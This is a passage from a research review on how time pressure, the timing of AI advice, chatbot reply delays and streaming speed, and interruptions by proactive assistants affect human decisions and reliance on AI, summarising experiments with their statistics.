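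Study 3 tested whether motivation would make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were more selective without being more suspicious overall. Still, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. This group got both the money and the feedback, so the study can't show which one helped.

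### Other recent experiments

Most other experiments from 2024 onwards give no clearer answer. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people do barely better than chance. Each participant made a judgment, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. For a third of the reviews, participants had to be correct within 30 seconds to earn a 50-cent bonus.

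Participants took 20 seconds on average with the time limit and 30 without it, so they hurried more than they needed to, as Gonthier's students did. In a statistical model, the type of pressure predicted accuracy, which was lower with the time limit. The type of pressure did not significantly predict how often people accepted advice that would have corrected them, or how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. Both rates did fall under the time limit for people who got explanations with the advice. That pattern would mean that hurried people used advice less well, rejecting more good advice and accepting more bad advice.

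Haduong and Smith think the time limit made people rely on the AI. One participant said that in the timed reviews they "ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". Some people probably responded this way, but the study found no significant change in its measures of reliance across the whole group.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 military cadets and officers played drone operators who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the rest, it would have gained a military advantage but harmed civilians or infrastructure. In half of the conditions, an AI gave a recommendation after participants had read the scenario.

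Participants attacked in 95.8% of the clearly justified cases, 1.8% of the clearly wrong ones and 60.3% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the deadline or the AI on these rates. This doesn't rule out an effect on reliance. If the AI sometimes recommends attacking and sometimes holding back, hurried people could follow its advice more often without changing the average attack rate.

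Participants did feel less responsible under the shorter deadline. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 70.8 with 4 seconds and 73.3 with 15. Having the AI lowered the average from 75.2 to 69.1. Salatino and colleagues take the deadline's effect as support for the idea that time pressure can lead to overreliance. But people may feel less responsible for a rushed decision because they had little time to consider it, whether or not they followed the AI.

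Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment that gives stronger evidence that time pressure does harm. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had people assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation. Participants caught fewer of the automation's mistakes when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that when people chose to take longer over a decision, they resisted wrong advice better but also rejected more advice that would have corrected a mistake. This fits the idea that people rely less on AI when they take their time, but it is only a correlation. In the same experiment, higher stakes made people take longer, yet these people tended to follow wrong advice more.

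### Does hurry hurt most when the AI is wrong?

The drift-diffusion model treated advice as a head start towards the AI's answer. With the invented values used earlier, hurrying lowered accuracy by 2 points when the advice was right and by 39 when it was wrong. The second alien experiment roughly fits this pattern, because hurried people with advice lost little accuracy on average but adopted more poor recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft's result also fits. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists gave the AI's estimate slightly more weight under a countdown, which fits too and was statistically significant (p = 0.017).

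Shaw and Nave's results don't fit the idea that advice gives people a head start. Time pressure lowered accuracy about as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, which is closer to what we'd expect if advice instead changed how people read the evidence. But their experiment was a poor test of which explanation is right. On about half of the problems, people never opened the chat, so they had no advice to follow. And frequent chatbot users got only 20.4% of problems right after wrong advice even without a time limit, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen another 39 points.

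The choice of problems also matters, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the same tempting one that people under pressure are likely to come up with on their own. In the model, a hurried person starts closer to the wrong answer even without the chatbot. Wrong advice can therefore add less to the harm from hurrying than it would in a task where the AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't.

The drone experiments also conflict with the model because participants with a reliable aid did better when hurried. For an aid that is right 95% of the time, the model's earlier values predict that hurrying lowers accuracy from about 93% to 89%. In the model, people weigh the advice the same way however much time they have. Rice's participants seem instead to have deferred to the aid when they were hurried and second-guessed it when they weren't. Second-guessing such a good aid lowers accuracy. On a yes-or-no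 task, someone who overrules it on one image in ten, without being able to tell when it is wrong, gets 86% right, compared with 95% for someone who always complies.

### Why the experiments disagree

Whether hurried people rely more on AI advice depends partly on how much time the advice saves. In the alien task, the recommendation was already on the screen, and following it was quicker than working through the rules. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat, enter a question and read the reply within 30 seconds, while the tempting answer to the problem took no effort. Boussemart's strike planners also had to call on their software, but they did so more often under pressure, presumably because matching missiles to missions by hand took longer. Hurry should therefore increase the use of advice when the advice is faster than the alternative.

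Whether it makes sense to rely more on an AI when hurried depends partly on its accuracy. In the second alien experiment, people working without AI scored 0.66 without timers, only slightly below the AI's 0.70, and 0.51 with timers. The timers didn't affect the AI's accuracy, so hurried participants had more reason to follow it. They also overrelied more on its poor recommendations, but this was partly a result of following it more often when that was reasonable. Hurried participants also had reason to follow Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which was right about half the time, while unaided people under the time limit got only a third of problems right. Yet the time limit didn't make participants follow the chatbot noticeably more, so the AI's relative accuracy can't be the whole explanation. They may not have known how accurate it was, since they saw only a few of its answers and got no feedback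 in Study 2.

Deadlines also differ in what happens when time runs out. The countdown in the alien study allowed late answers, so people could keep checking the AI's recommendation after the numbers turned red. Shaw and Nave counted late answers as errors. This removed the slowest responses from the completed answers, and those may have come disproportionately from people who were still checking the chatbot. The drone operators' 4-second limit was stricter still, because the next scenario began automatically if they hadn't responded.

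It also matters whether the same people work both with and without a deadline. In the first alien experiment, people alternated between the two, and overreliance did not increase significantly under a deadline. In the second, each person worked under only one condition, and overreliance did increase. Haduong and Smith had the same people work under both conditions, as did Salatino and colleagues. If the habits people form under a deadline persist after it is lifted, as they did in the alien task, these experiments could have missed a real effect. Carry-over can't explain Shaw and Nave's result, because they used separate groups.

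A deadline can apply to different stages of a decision. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues, who had people make a judgment before they saw the AI's. Giving people less time to study the case before that judgment didn't consistently make them rely on the AI more. Giving them less time to revise it afterwards usually made them rely on the AI less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a similar result, perhaps from the same experiment: people with more time were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's. Keeping an existing answer saves time, so hurried people may be more likely to stay with whichever answer came first, whether it was their own or the AI's.

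## Does it matter when the AI's answer appears?

If hurried people tend to stay with whichever answer came first, it should matter whether they form a view before or after they see the AI's. A security officer checking an X-ray of a suitcase would start from the software's verdict if they read it first, and from what they saw if they looked at the image first. The software's speed could matter for the same reason, because a reply that takes ten seconds to arrive gives the officer ten seconds to think before seeing it.

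### Advice before or after inspection

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, varied when an automated aid gave its advice in a luggage-screening task. In the first experiment, the advice came before participants inspected each X-ray. In the second, it came after the inspection but before the final decision. Some participants screened alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had an aid of low reliability. Every participant worked under two time limits, 4.5 and 9 seconds per X-ray.

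With advice first, people did worse when they had less time, with or without an aid. With judgment first, the shorter limit hurt only people without an aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment.

The loss of accuracy when advice comes first is hard to reconcile with the idea that advice gives people a head start towards the aid's answer. In the drift-diffusion model, with the invented values used earlier and an aid that is right 90% of the time, hurrying lowers accuracy by 15 points for a person without the aid. For a person with the aid, it lowers accuracy by about 6 points if advice is a head start, and by about 14 points if advice instead changes how people read the evidence. The 14-point drop is much closer to what Rieger and Manzey found.

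A short calculation shows how advice that comes later could make up for a rushed inspection. Suppose a person alone is right with probability p and the aid is right with probability q, and they make their mistakes independently. When the two disagree, the person switches to the aid's answer with probability s, without being able to tell which of them is right. Then:

accuracy after advice = p + s(q − p)

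Suppose hurrying lowers a person's own accuracy from 88% to 73%, the aid is right 90% of the time, and the person switches to the aid's answer in half of the disagreements. Final accuracy is then 89% without time pressure and 81.5% with it, so the advice cuts the loss from 15 points to 7.5. In general, if the person switches in a fraction s of disagreements, the loss shrinks to (1 − s) times its original size.

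By this formula, the loss disappears only if people always switch. Rieger and Manzey's participants can't have done that, because person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have alone. Perhaps hurried screeners knew they had seen too little and switched more often than they did with more time, or perhaps some loss remained but was too small for the experiment to detect.

Neither experiment found any benefit from time pressure, unlike the drone studies by Rice and colleagues, where it helped mainly when targets were hard to find. The difficulty of the images might explain the difference.

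Rieger and Manzey also tested the two orders in separate experiments, so other differences, such as who took part, could partly explain the contrast between them. In the alien task, where people were randomly assigned to an order, scores fell by the same small amount under time pressure whichever order they used, although Swaroop and colleagues found that people were significantly faster when the advice came first. The evidence that judging first has a protective effect therefore comes from one comparison between experiments, and the effect may not extend to tasks in which people can check the advice against written rules.

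### Which stage the deadline cuts short

When people judge first and see the AI's advice afterwards, a deadline can apply to their initial judgment or to their decision after seeing the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied these deadlines separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants solved spatial reasoning problems and estimated how many objects they saw.

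People followed the AI less when they had less time for the final decision, probably because keeping an existing answer is quick. The effect of a shorter first stage depended on the task.

A rushed final stage can reduce overreliance and still make decisions worse. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time. If a deadline cuts the share of disagreements in which the person switches from 50% to 30%, the formula gives these results:

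| | Switches in 50% of disagreements | Switches in 30% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer for a wrong one | 7.0% of cases | 4.2% of cases |
| Gives up a wrong answer for a right one | 12.0% of cases | 7.2% of cases |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 73% |

Someone who measured only overreliance would conclude that the deadline had helped. That would be true if the AI were less accurate than the person.

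Some of the disagreement between experiments may also arise because they set the deadline at different points. Rieger and Manzey limited the time for inspecting the X-ray, so in their second experiment the advice arrived after the timed stage. The countdown in the alien task covered both stages, and participants could divide the time as they liked. Swaroop and colleagues note that the small rise in overreliance they saw when participants made their own judgment first probably depended on how rushed people were at each stage.

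### Longer decisions with a chatbot

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) studied a decision that takes longer than screening a suitcase and needs written reasons as well as a yes or no. They asked 393 people recruited online to act as members of a city council. A company that had contaminated the local water offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants used seven documents to decide whether to accept the offer and to write an essay explaining their decision. The documents included a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a leaked company estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

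Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot study without a time limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average. Zhi and colleagues also varied when participants could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to ask questions about the documents. Some had it only for the first third of the time, some throughout, some only for the last third, and some not at all.

An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on how trustworthy a document was. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. Participants then summarised the documents from memory, for up to seven points. The average scores, adjusted for people's prior use of chatbots and their attitudes to them, were as follows:

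| Access to the chatbot | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People with 10 minutes wrote the best essays when they had the chatbot from the start, while those with 30 minutes wrote the best ones when they started alone. The interaction between access and available time was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

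With 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access scored significantly higher than those with late access, but not significantly higher than those with no chatbot. Late access may have done some harm, since people who had the chatbot for only about the last three minutes scored lower than those who never had it. However, this difference could be chance, and 38% of the late-access group reported making little or no use of the chatbot. The study therefore gives good evidence that early access is better than late access when time is short, but weaker evidence that early access is better than no chatbot.

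With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The largest gap, 1.26 points between late and early access, was a little over twice its standard error. That would be significant in a single planned comparison, but not after correcting for comparing every pair of groups. The study does show that extra time helped people much more when they started without AI. Moving from 10 to 30 minutes added 3.91 points with late access and 3.01 with no access, but 1.22 with continuous access and 0.71 with early access.

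With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered less than people who never had it, and this was the only statistically significant difference in recall. People with early access also remembered less than those with none, but that difference narrowly missed significance. With 10 minutes, all four groups remembered about the same small amount.

Zhi and colleagues also logged which documents people opened, which gives a partial record of their deliberation. Among those with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout looked at an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people without it. People with the chatbot throughout saw an average of 6.73 valid arguments in its replies, but their essays contained only 4.42. People with late access saw fewer valid arguments in the replies (3.65) but included more in their essays (5.25).

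Most people who had the chatbot from the start used it to summarise or clarify the documents rather than to do the task for them. Zhi and colleagues suggest that early replies still anchored people to particular documents and ideas. Another possibility is that people who had read a good summary felt they knew enough. The records of what people opened fit both explanations.

One of their comparisons probably exaggerates the effect. They counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. Between 10 and 30 minutes, this count rose by 1.80 with late access and 2.10 with none, but by only 0.28 with early access and 0.07 with continuous access. The count excludes any argument the chatbot mentioned, even if the person also found it in the documents, so people who got more arguments from the chatbot had fewer left that could count as their own. The total number of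 arguments, which doesn't have this problem, differed less. It rose by 2.67 with late access, 2.09 with none, 1.16 with continuous access and 0.84 with early access.

People who got the chatbot late wrote less one-sided essays than people who spent 30 minutes without it. The average gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was significantly smaller with late access (3.42) than without the chatbot (4.41), and the essays contained about as many arguments. Eight people who had written only arguments against the offer added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour after consulting the chatbot. One of them had just asked whether the city should accept, and the chatbot listed the pros and cons.

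Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests in which the chatbot misrepresented a document, so these results are not about overreliance in the usual sense. Starting with the chatbot seems to have put people at some disadvantage even when what it told them was accurate. The study also doesn't show who made the better decision about the water, since the score measures how well people argued, not which side they chose.

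Zhi and colleagues cite two other experiments in which people had enough time and did better when the AI came later. In one, students learned more from a chatbot's explanations of maths problems if they had tried the problems first. In the other, people wrote more original stories when they had the AI only for the second half than when they had it throughout. These findings may not apply to short deadlines, because someone who has only ten minutes for seven documents may never form a view of their own to improve.

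Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups. People who think less critically when they start with a chatbot may therefore not notice, and asking users which arrangement helps them think is unlikely to show which one does.

### How long people wait for a reply

Designers have generally treated any delay as a drawback. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classic guidelines, which say that a response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within about 1 second keeps the user's train of thought going, and after about 10 seconds attention drifts. An early analysis of conversation with computers suggested that even a pause of about four seconds could disrupt the conversation.

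These thresholds come from research on whether people stay engaged, not on whether they judge the response well. A delay can harm both. In one study that Tan and colleagues describe, adding half a second to every action in a data-visualisation tool led people to explore less of the data and make fewer or poorer observations. But other research they cite suggests that people match their pace to the system's, so a very fast system rushes them into errors. In some older experiments, waits of about two seconds raised arousal and reduced accuracy, while waits of eight or nine seconds caused more strain and frustration.

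Tan and colleagues tested whether these ideas apply to chatbots. They gave 240 people in the United States three writing or advice tasks each, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist. Participants could ask GPT-4o for help as often as they liked. The software delayed the first word of each reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and then displayed the text at the same speed for everyone.

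People sent about as many prompts with a 20-second wait as with a 2-second one, and they copied and pasted the chatbot's text about as often. The kind of task made more difference to the number of prompts, which averaged 6.20 for creative tasks and 5.14 for advice tasks. The length of the wait made no significant difference to how hurried or frustrated people felt, or to how hard they felt they had worked.

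The length of the wait did change how people saw the replies, even though the same model produced them all. On a seven-point scale, people who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness on average, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 2-second group also rated the replies less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). The 20-second group's usefulness ratings didn't differ significantly from those of either other group.

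The delay affected only two of the seven qualities that participants rated, thoughtfulness and usefulness, and the differences were small, at about a third of a point or less. With a strict correction for testing seven qualities, the result for thoughtfulness would be borderline and the result for usefulness would no longer be statistically significant.

The experiment may also have made waiting unusually easy. Participants had no deadline, had everything they needed in one window, and faced no consequences for taking longer. Someone with a queue of cases might be less patient during a 20-second wait, or might switch to something else.

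### Does a delay lead to scrutiny or to trust?

People could use a delay to think about the problem, or they could take it as a sign that the AI is thinking. Zhi and colleagues suggest slowing chatbots down to give users time to form their own thoughts, but users who conclude that a slow answer is a careful one have less reason to check it.

In Tan's experiment, 140 people noticed a delay and described how it had affected them. Forty-three of them (31%) thought the AI was thinking or processing. Another 63 said the delay had made little or no difference. Only five, all of whom waited 9 seconds, said they had used the time for things such as planning their next question or rereading the instructions. A blank pause doesn't seem to have prompted much conscious deliberation, though people can think during a wait without mentioning it.

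However, ratings of trustworthiness didn't change significantly with the wait, and some people took a long wait as a sign of trouble. One person who waited 20 seconds said it "made me question if my internet cut off". A person can also find an answer thoughtful and still check it. Tan and colleagues didn't plant errors in the replies, so they couldn't measure whether people who waited longer accepted more wrong answers or caught more.

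Tan and colleagues cite earlier research with mixed findings on delays. In one study, users of image generators often took a longer wait to mean that the AI was "thinking harder", and sometimes rated identical pictures more highly. In another, displaying a message such as "Analyzing your request..." during a pause made people trust the system more. But Tan and colleagues also cite evidence that well-designed delays can help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and reduce overreliance.

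An experiment could separate the two effects by varying both the delay and whether the answer is right. If the delay only increases trust, people should accept more answers, both right and wrong. If the delay leads them to check the answers, they should reject more of the wrong ones without rejecting many more of the right ones. Ratings of thoughtfulness can't distinguish these cases.

Users are sometimes right to treat a slow answer as a careful one. Some AI systems offer a slower mode that does more reasoning and is meant to be more accurate, so a long wait can be informative about the answer. In Tan's experiment, the delay was uninformative because the software created it. Users usually can't tell whether a delay comes from extra reasoning, a busy server, or a pause that a designer added for effect. Tan and colleagues cite a classification of manipulative design that calls this last case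 "performative deliberation".

### Streaming faster than people can read

After the wait for the first word, most chatbots stream the rest of the reply, displaying it piece by piece as the model generates it. Tan and colleagues streamed their replies at 25 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of a word. That is roughly 1,100 words a minute (25 × 60 × 0.75), using the common rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. People read silently at around 240 words a minute, by common estimates.

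At those speeds, a 400-word reply takes about 21 seconds to appear and 100 seconds to read. The text would have to slow to about 5 tokens per second to match the reader's pace.

Reading time may help explain why the delay changed people's behavior so little. With a 2-second delay before the first word, someone who reads all 400 words finishes 102 seconds after sending the prompt; with a 20-second delay, they finish after 120 seconds. A tenfold increase in the delay makes the whole exchange less than a fifth longer. For someone who only skims the reply, the delay would be a much larger share of the total time.

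Streamed text stays on the screen, so reading it isn't strictly machine-paced. People can read as slowly as they like, but they may not. Gonthier's students hurried through their puzzles although they had plenty of time, and a reader who is still on the first paragraph when the last one appears might also feel behind. This is a guess, since Tan and colleagues used the same streaming speed for everyone and list the pace of streaming as something that still needs testing.

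Fast streaming can also change the order in which people read a reply. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 words of reasons before its recommendation so that the user can weigh the reasons first. At 25 tokens per second, the recommendation appears after about 11 seconds, when the user has read fewer than 50 of the 200 words. A user who glances down the screen at that point sees the recommendation before reading most of the reasons.

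## What do interruptions do to a decision in progress?

People control roughly when a chatbot answers their questions, but an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions can interrupt them at any point, including halfway through a decision. Psychologists studied interruptions by phone calls and messages long before such assistants existed, and their work explains how a break of a few seconds can do harm.

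### How people lose their place

Altmann and Trafton (2002) proposed memory for goals, an explanation that much later research builds on. A goal here is something a person intends to do, such as checking a patient's kidney function before choosing a dose. *Interrupting Problem Solving* explains that in ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, a suspended goal used to stay perfectly available, so returning to it took no extra time or effort. Altmann and Trafton instead treated goals like other memories, which fade when people don't use them.

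While a doctor works on the dose, she keeps using that goal, so its activation (how readily it comes to mind) stays high. When a message about another patient arrives, she takes up a new goal and the activation of the old one starts to fall. To resume, she has to retrieve the old goal, which now competes with the newer one and with other steps she has recently done or planned. A cue, such as a half-completed form on the screen, can help by adding activation. If the goal is weak and has no cue, she may take longer to retrieve it, which lengthens the resumption lag, the time between the end of the interruption and her first action on the original task. She may instead retrieve a neighbouring step by mistake, and so skip or repeat a step.

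ACT-R also gives a rate of fading. With its usual decay setting, the equation is:

activation = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

Each t is the number of seconds since one of the times the person used the memory. For a goal the doctor has used only once, the sum inside the brackets is 1 after one second, 0.5 after four seconds and 0.25 after 16. Most of the loss comes early, so even a short interruption should matter.

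In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) tested interruptions lasting a few seconds. Participants had to keep their place in a sequence of steps, each with its own requirements. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate of sequence errors, in which participants did the wrong step, on the trials that followed. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the task, doubled it. Other kinds of error didn't increase, which suggests that participants could still concentrate on the step they were doing.

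This kind of error could be hard to notice in a real decision. A doctor who returns to a prescription and wrongly remembers having checked for drug interactions will think she has finished deliberating. But participants in the experiment had to keep track of their own place, whereas software that displays completed checks would show the doctor that she had missed one.

Resumption lag measures only part of the delay an interruption causes. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, measured more than 13,000 interruptions and found that people kept getting faster over their first ten responses after an interruption, or about 15 seconds. They suggest that people retrieve the lost context piece by piece. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people solving simple puzzles and found that they took longer to retrieve a goal when it had been suspended for longer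 or the interruption was more complex. An AI suggestion that people have to read and evaluate could therefore slow them down more than a simple notification that interrupts them for the same amount of time.

### Interrupted nurses

In *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Woods and colleagues, 2010), observers watched 98 nurses prepare and give medicines 4,271 times on six wards of two teaching hospitals in Sydney. They recorded interruptions and procedural failures as they happened, then compared their notes with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

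Nurses were interrupted during 53.1% of medication administrations, according to Medical Xpress' *Interruptions associated with medication errors by nurses* (2010). The clinical error rate was 25.3% without interruptions and 38.9% with three, and the rate of procedural failures rose from 69.6% to 84.6%. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four.

The study can't establish that interruptions caused the extra errors, because nobody assigned the interruptions at random. A patient who needs complicated medicines takes longer to treat, which leaves more time for both mistakes and interruptions. An understaffed ward could produce more of both. A nurse already in difficulty might also attract questions or offers of help, so the trouble would come before the interruption. The nurses were volunteers, and they may have behaved differently with an observer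 present.

Even if interruptions caused the whole difference, removing them would leave clinical errors in about a quarter of administrations. A summary from Macquarie University calls interruptions "only one contributor to errors".

### When interruptions do little harm

Giving medicines means following steps in order, and memory-for-goals theory predicts that interruptions will disrupt this kind of task. They may disrupt choosing between options less. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports an experiment in which people were interrupted while gathering information for a choice. It found no evidence that they gathered information differently afterwards, and overall their choices were no worse. The results are consistent with people remembering part of what they had seen and combining it with what they looked at next.

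Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people completed interrupted tasks in less time, with no difference in quality. People seemed to compensate for interruptions by working faster, and they reported more stress, frustration, effort and time pressure. Interruptions can therefore make people hurry even without a deadline, which might lower quality on tasks where careful checking matters more.

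Other studies found that interruptions hurt performance. In *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, Conard and Marsh had 110 students complete a jigsaw puzzle. Students without interruptions were 26% faster than those with one interruption and 30% faster than those with several. People who are behind can often shorten office work, but they still have to place every piece of a jigsaw. *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that researchers at George Mason University found interruptions lowered both the quality and speed of people's work.

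Task difficulty may explain some of this disagreement. In experiments from the 1990s, Speier, Valacich and Vessey found that interruptions improved performance on simple decision tasks and worsened it on complex ones. A simple task leaves attention to spare, and an interruption may prompt people to concentrate harder when they return.

### Assistants that offer help unprompted

Researchers call an AI system proactive if it offers help without being asked. Most experiments on proactive assistants involve programming, where software can follow a person's work line by line.

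Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, varied when an assistant suggested code to nine developers during their daily work. At first it made suggestions after every keystroke, and developers accepted 4.9% of them. When it waited for a fixed pause in typing (between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, depending on the day), they accepted 15.4%. In the final phase, the software adjusted the pause based on how many suggestions the developer had recently accepted, and developers accepted 18.6%.

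The acceptance rate can rise without people getting more help, simply because the software stops showing suggestions that nobody wants. Seeing fewer unwanted suggestions is still an improvement for someone trying to concentrate. Developers accepted 267 of 5,460 suggestions in the first phase, 189 of 1,225 in the second and 192 of 1,032 in the third. The totals aren't directly comparable because the amount of use differed between phases. The phases also came in a fixed order, so growing familiarity with the tool could explain part of the rise.

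Al Awad and colleagues treated a rejection within 0.3 seconds as blind, meaning the developer hadn't read the suggestion. Blind rejections fell from 8.3% of suggestions to 0.3%, but this drop explains little of the rise in acceptance. Excluding all 453 blind rejections from the first phase raises its acceptance rate only from 4.9% to 5.3%. Developers may have taken slightly longer than 0.3 seconds to dismiss many other badly timed suggestions.

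The adaptive version may hinder deliberation because it shortens the pause when people accept more suggestions, so someone who accepts them without checking gets the next one sooner. The pause varied only between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds while people were writing code, which probably made little difference. A system that used the same rule to pace whole decisions could give careless people less and less time to think.

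Acceptance is also a poor measure of the quality of the result. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured quality directly. In the study, 65 students programmed for 20 minutes each with an ordinary chatbot and one of three proactive versions. The percentage of test cases their code passed was 11.6% to 18.0% higher with the proactive versions. Some of this gain may have come from those versions' access to the students' code, which the ordinary chatbot couldn't see, rather than from their taking the initiative.

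One version interrupted students more, waiting 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and showing five at a time instead of three. Only 47% of the students who used it preferred it to the ordinary chatbot, compared with 90% for a similar version that interrupted less. Students who were interrupted more opened more suggestions per task (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although neither difference was statistically significant. They still passed more tests than they did with the ordinary chatbot, so the extra interruptions annoyed people without clearly undoing the benefit. Chen and colleagues had also removed the prompts that guided the suggestions' content, so worse suggestions may account for some of the annoyance.

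### Natural breakpoints

Memory for goals implies that an interruption does more harm when a person is holding more in mind. A programmer halfway through a function has to remember what the next few lines should do and which cases they still have to handle. Once the function is finished and running, the code records most of this, so there is less to forget. A moment like this, between one piece of work and the next, is a natural breakpoint.

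In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers completed three small projects, one with an assistant that only answered requests and two with proactive assistants. The proactive assistants intervened 398 times. Programmers engaged with 53.3% of these interventions, ignored or missed 34.7%, and were disrupted by 12.1%. They engaged most often with interventions that came after they had changed several lines at once (73.1%), written a comment (69.2%) or run the program (66.7%).

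The assistant treated a long pause as a sign of low mental workload, but programmers said they were usually thinking through a design or a problem when they paused. Comments and text selections also caused false alarms, because some people write comments as notes to themselves and select text to help them focus.

On a seven-point scale, programmers rated disruption at 1.56 with the assistant that waited for requests, 4.61 with a basic proactive assistant, and 3.78 with a proactive assistant that also displayed what the AI was doing. The difference between the two proactive assistants could be chance. Project times did not differ significantly between the assistants. The study could not have detected much difference in code quality, because programmers passed every test in 50 of the 54 projects.

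Data from Pu and colleagues suggest that programmers may be worse placed to handle an interruption while deciding what to build than while building it. Of the 1,004 interactions they recorded, 55 (5.5%) were disruptive. The rate was about 4.7% while programmers were implementing planned code, under 2% in debugging and refactoring, and about 10.7% in the remaining stages, mainly designing, analysing and reorganising code. Pu and colleagues conclude that programmers were more easily disrupted during implementation, because 18 of the 55 disruptions (32.7%) happened then, but implementation also accounted for 38.2% of all interactions. The rates are only a rough guide because they include interactions that the programmers started themselves.

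In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional developers in their normal work for five days. Developers engaged with 52% of the 155 offers of help that came just after a commit, when a developer saves finished work to the project's history. They engaged with 31% of the 39 offers that came after they had rejected an AI edit, and dismissed 62%.

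These offers differed in content as well as timing. The assistant offered to review new work after a commit, but after a rejected edit it offered more help with something the developer had just turned down. One developer said this felt "like advertisement". The assistant also interrupted developers mid-task when they typed an unclear request, and they engaged with 46% of those 35 offers. With so few offers, the difference between 46% and the 52% after commits is too small to show that commits were the better moment.

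Writing has fewer obvious breakpoints than programming. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out that a pause can mean a writer is concentrating, stuck or rereading. They gave 16 people a proactive writing assistant for a week, and people often ignored its suggestions to avoid breaking their flow. They didn't test whether the writing improved. They describe an experiment by Yin and colleagues that did find more creative stories, but a human played the AI and could judge when to step in.

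*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) used a short pause in typing to trigger suggestions for people writing short stories. In the first study, with 11 people, the suggestions seemed to help with expressiveness and exploring ideas, but also caused friction over timing and control. The second study, with 10 people, kept the same trigger, but the software sometimes used typing and editing patterns to choose what kind of help to offer. Writers engaged much more with those suggestions. Engagement can therefore rise without any change in timing, which is a reason for caution about Kuo's comparison.

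Developers of these systems are trying to recognise more precisely when not to interrupt. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes software that withholds suggestions when a programmer is typing quickly, correcting a lot or running into many errors. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) uses the electrical activity of the skin to look for signs of mental overload. In tests of *Pro²Assist* (2026), a system that guides people through practical tasks, however, false detections led to interruptions in the middle of a step.

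### Interruptions that carry advice

An AI suggestion about the prescription a doctor is writing interrupts her, as a phone call about another patient would, but unlike the call, it also gives her an answer. If the suggestion is right, the information may help her more than the interruption hurts. If it is wrong, she has to recover her place while trying not to anchor on the wrong answer.

Relevant interruptions don't necessarily disrupt people less. Mark and colleagues found that an interruption's context made no difference. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) studied an assistant that comments while a separate AI agent writes code. Users valued comments that let them catch the agent's unwanted decisions early. But comments about steps too far ahead increased their mental load, especially in quick succession, because each one made them think another step ahead. One user described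 ending up in a "loop of thinking ahead".

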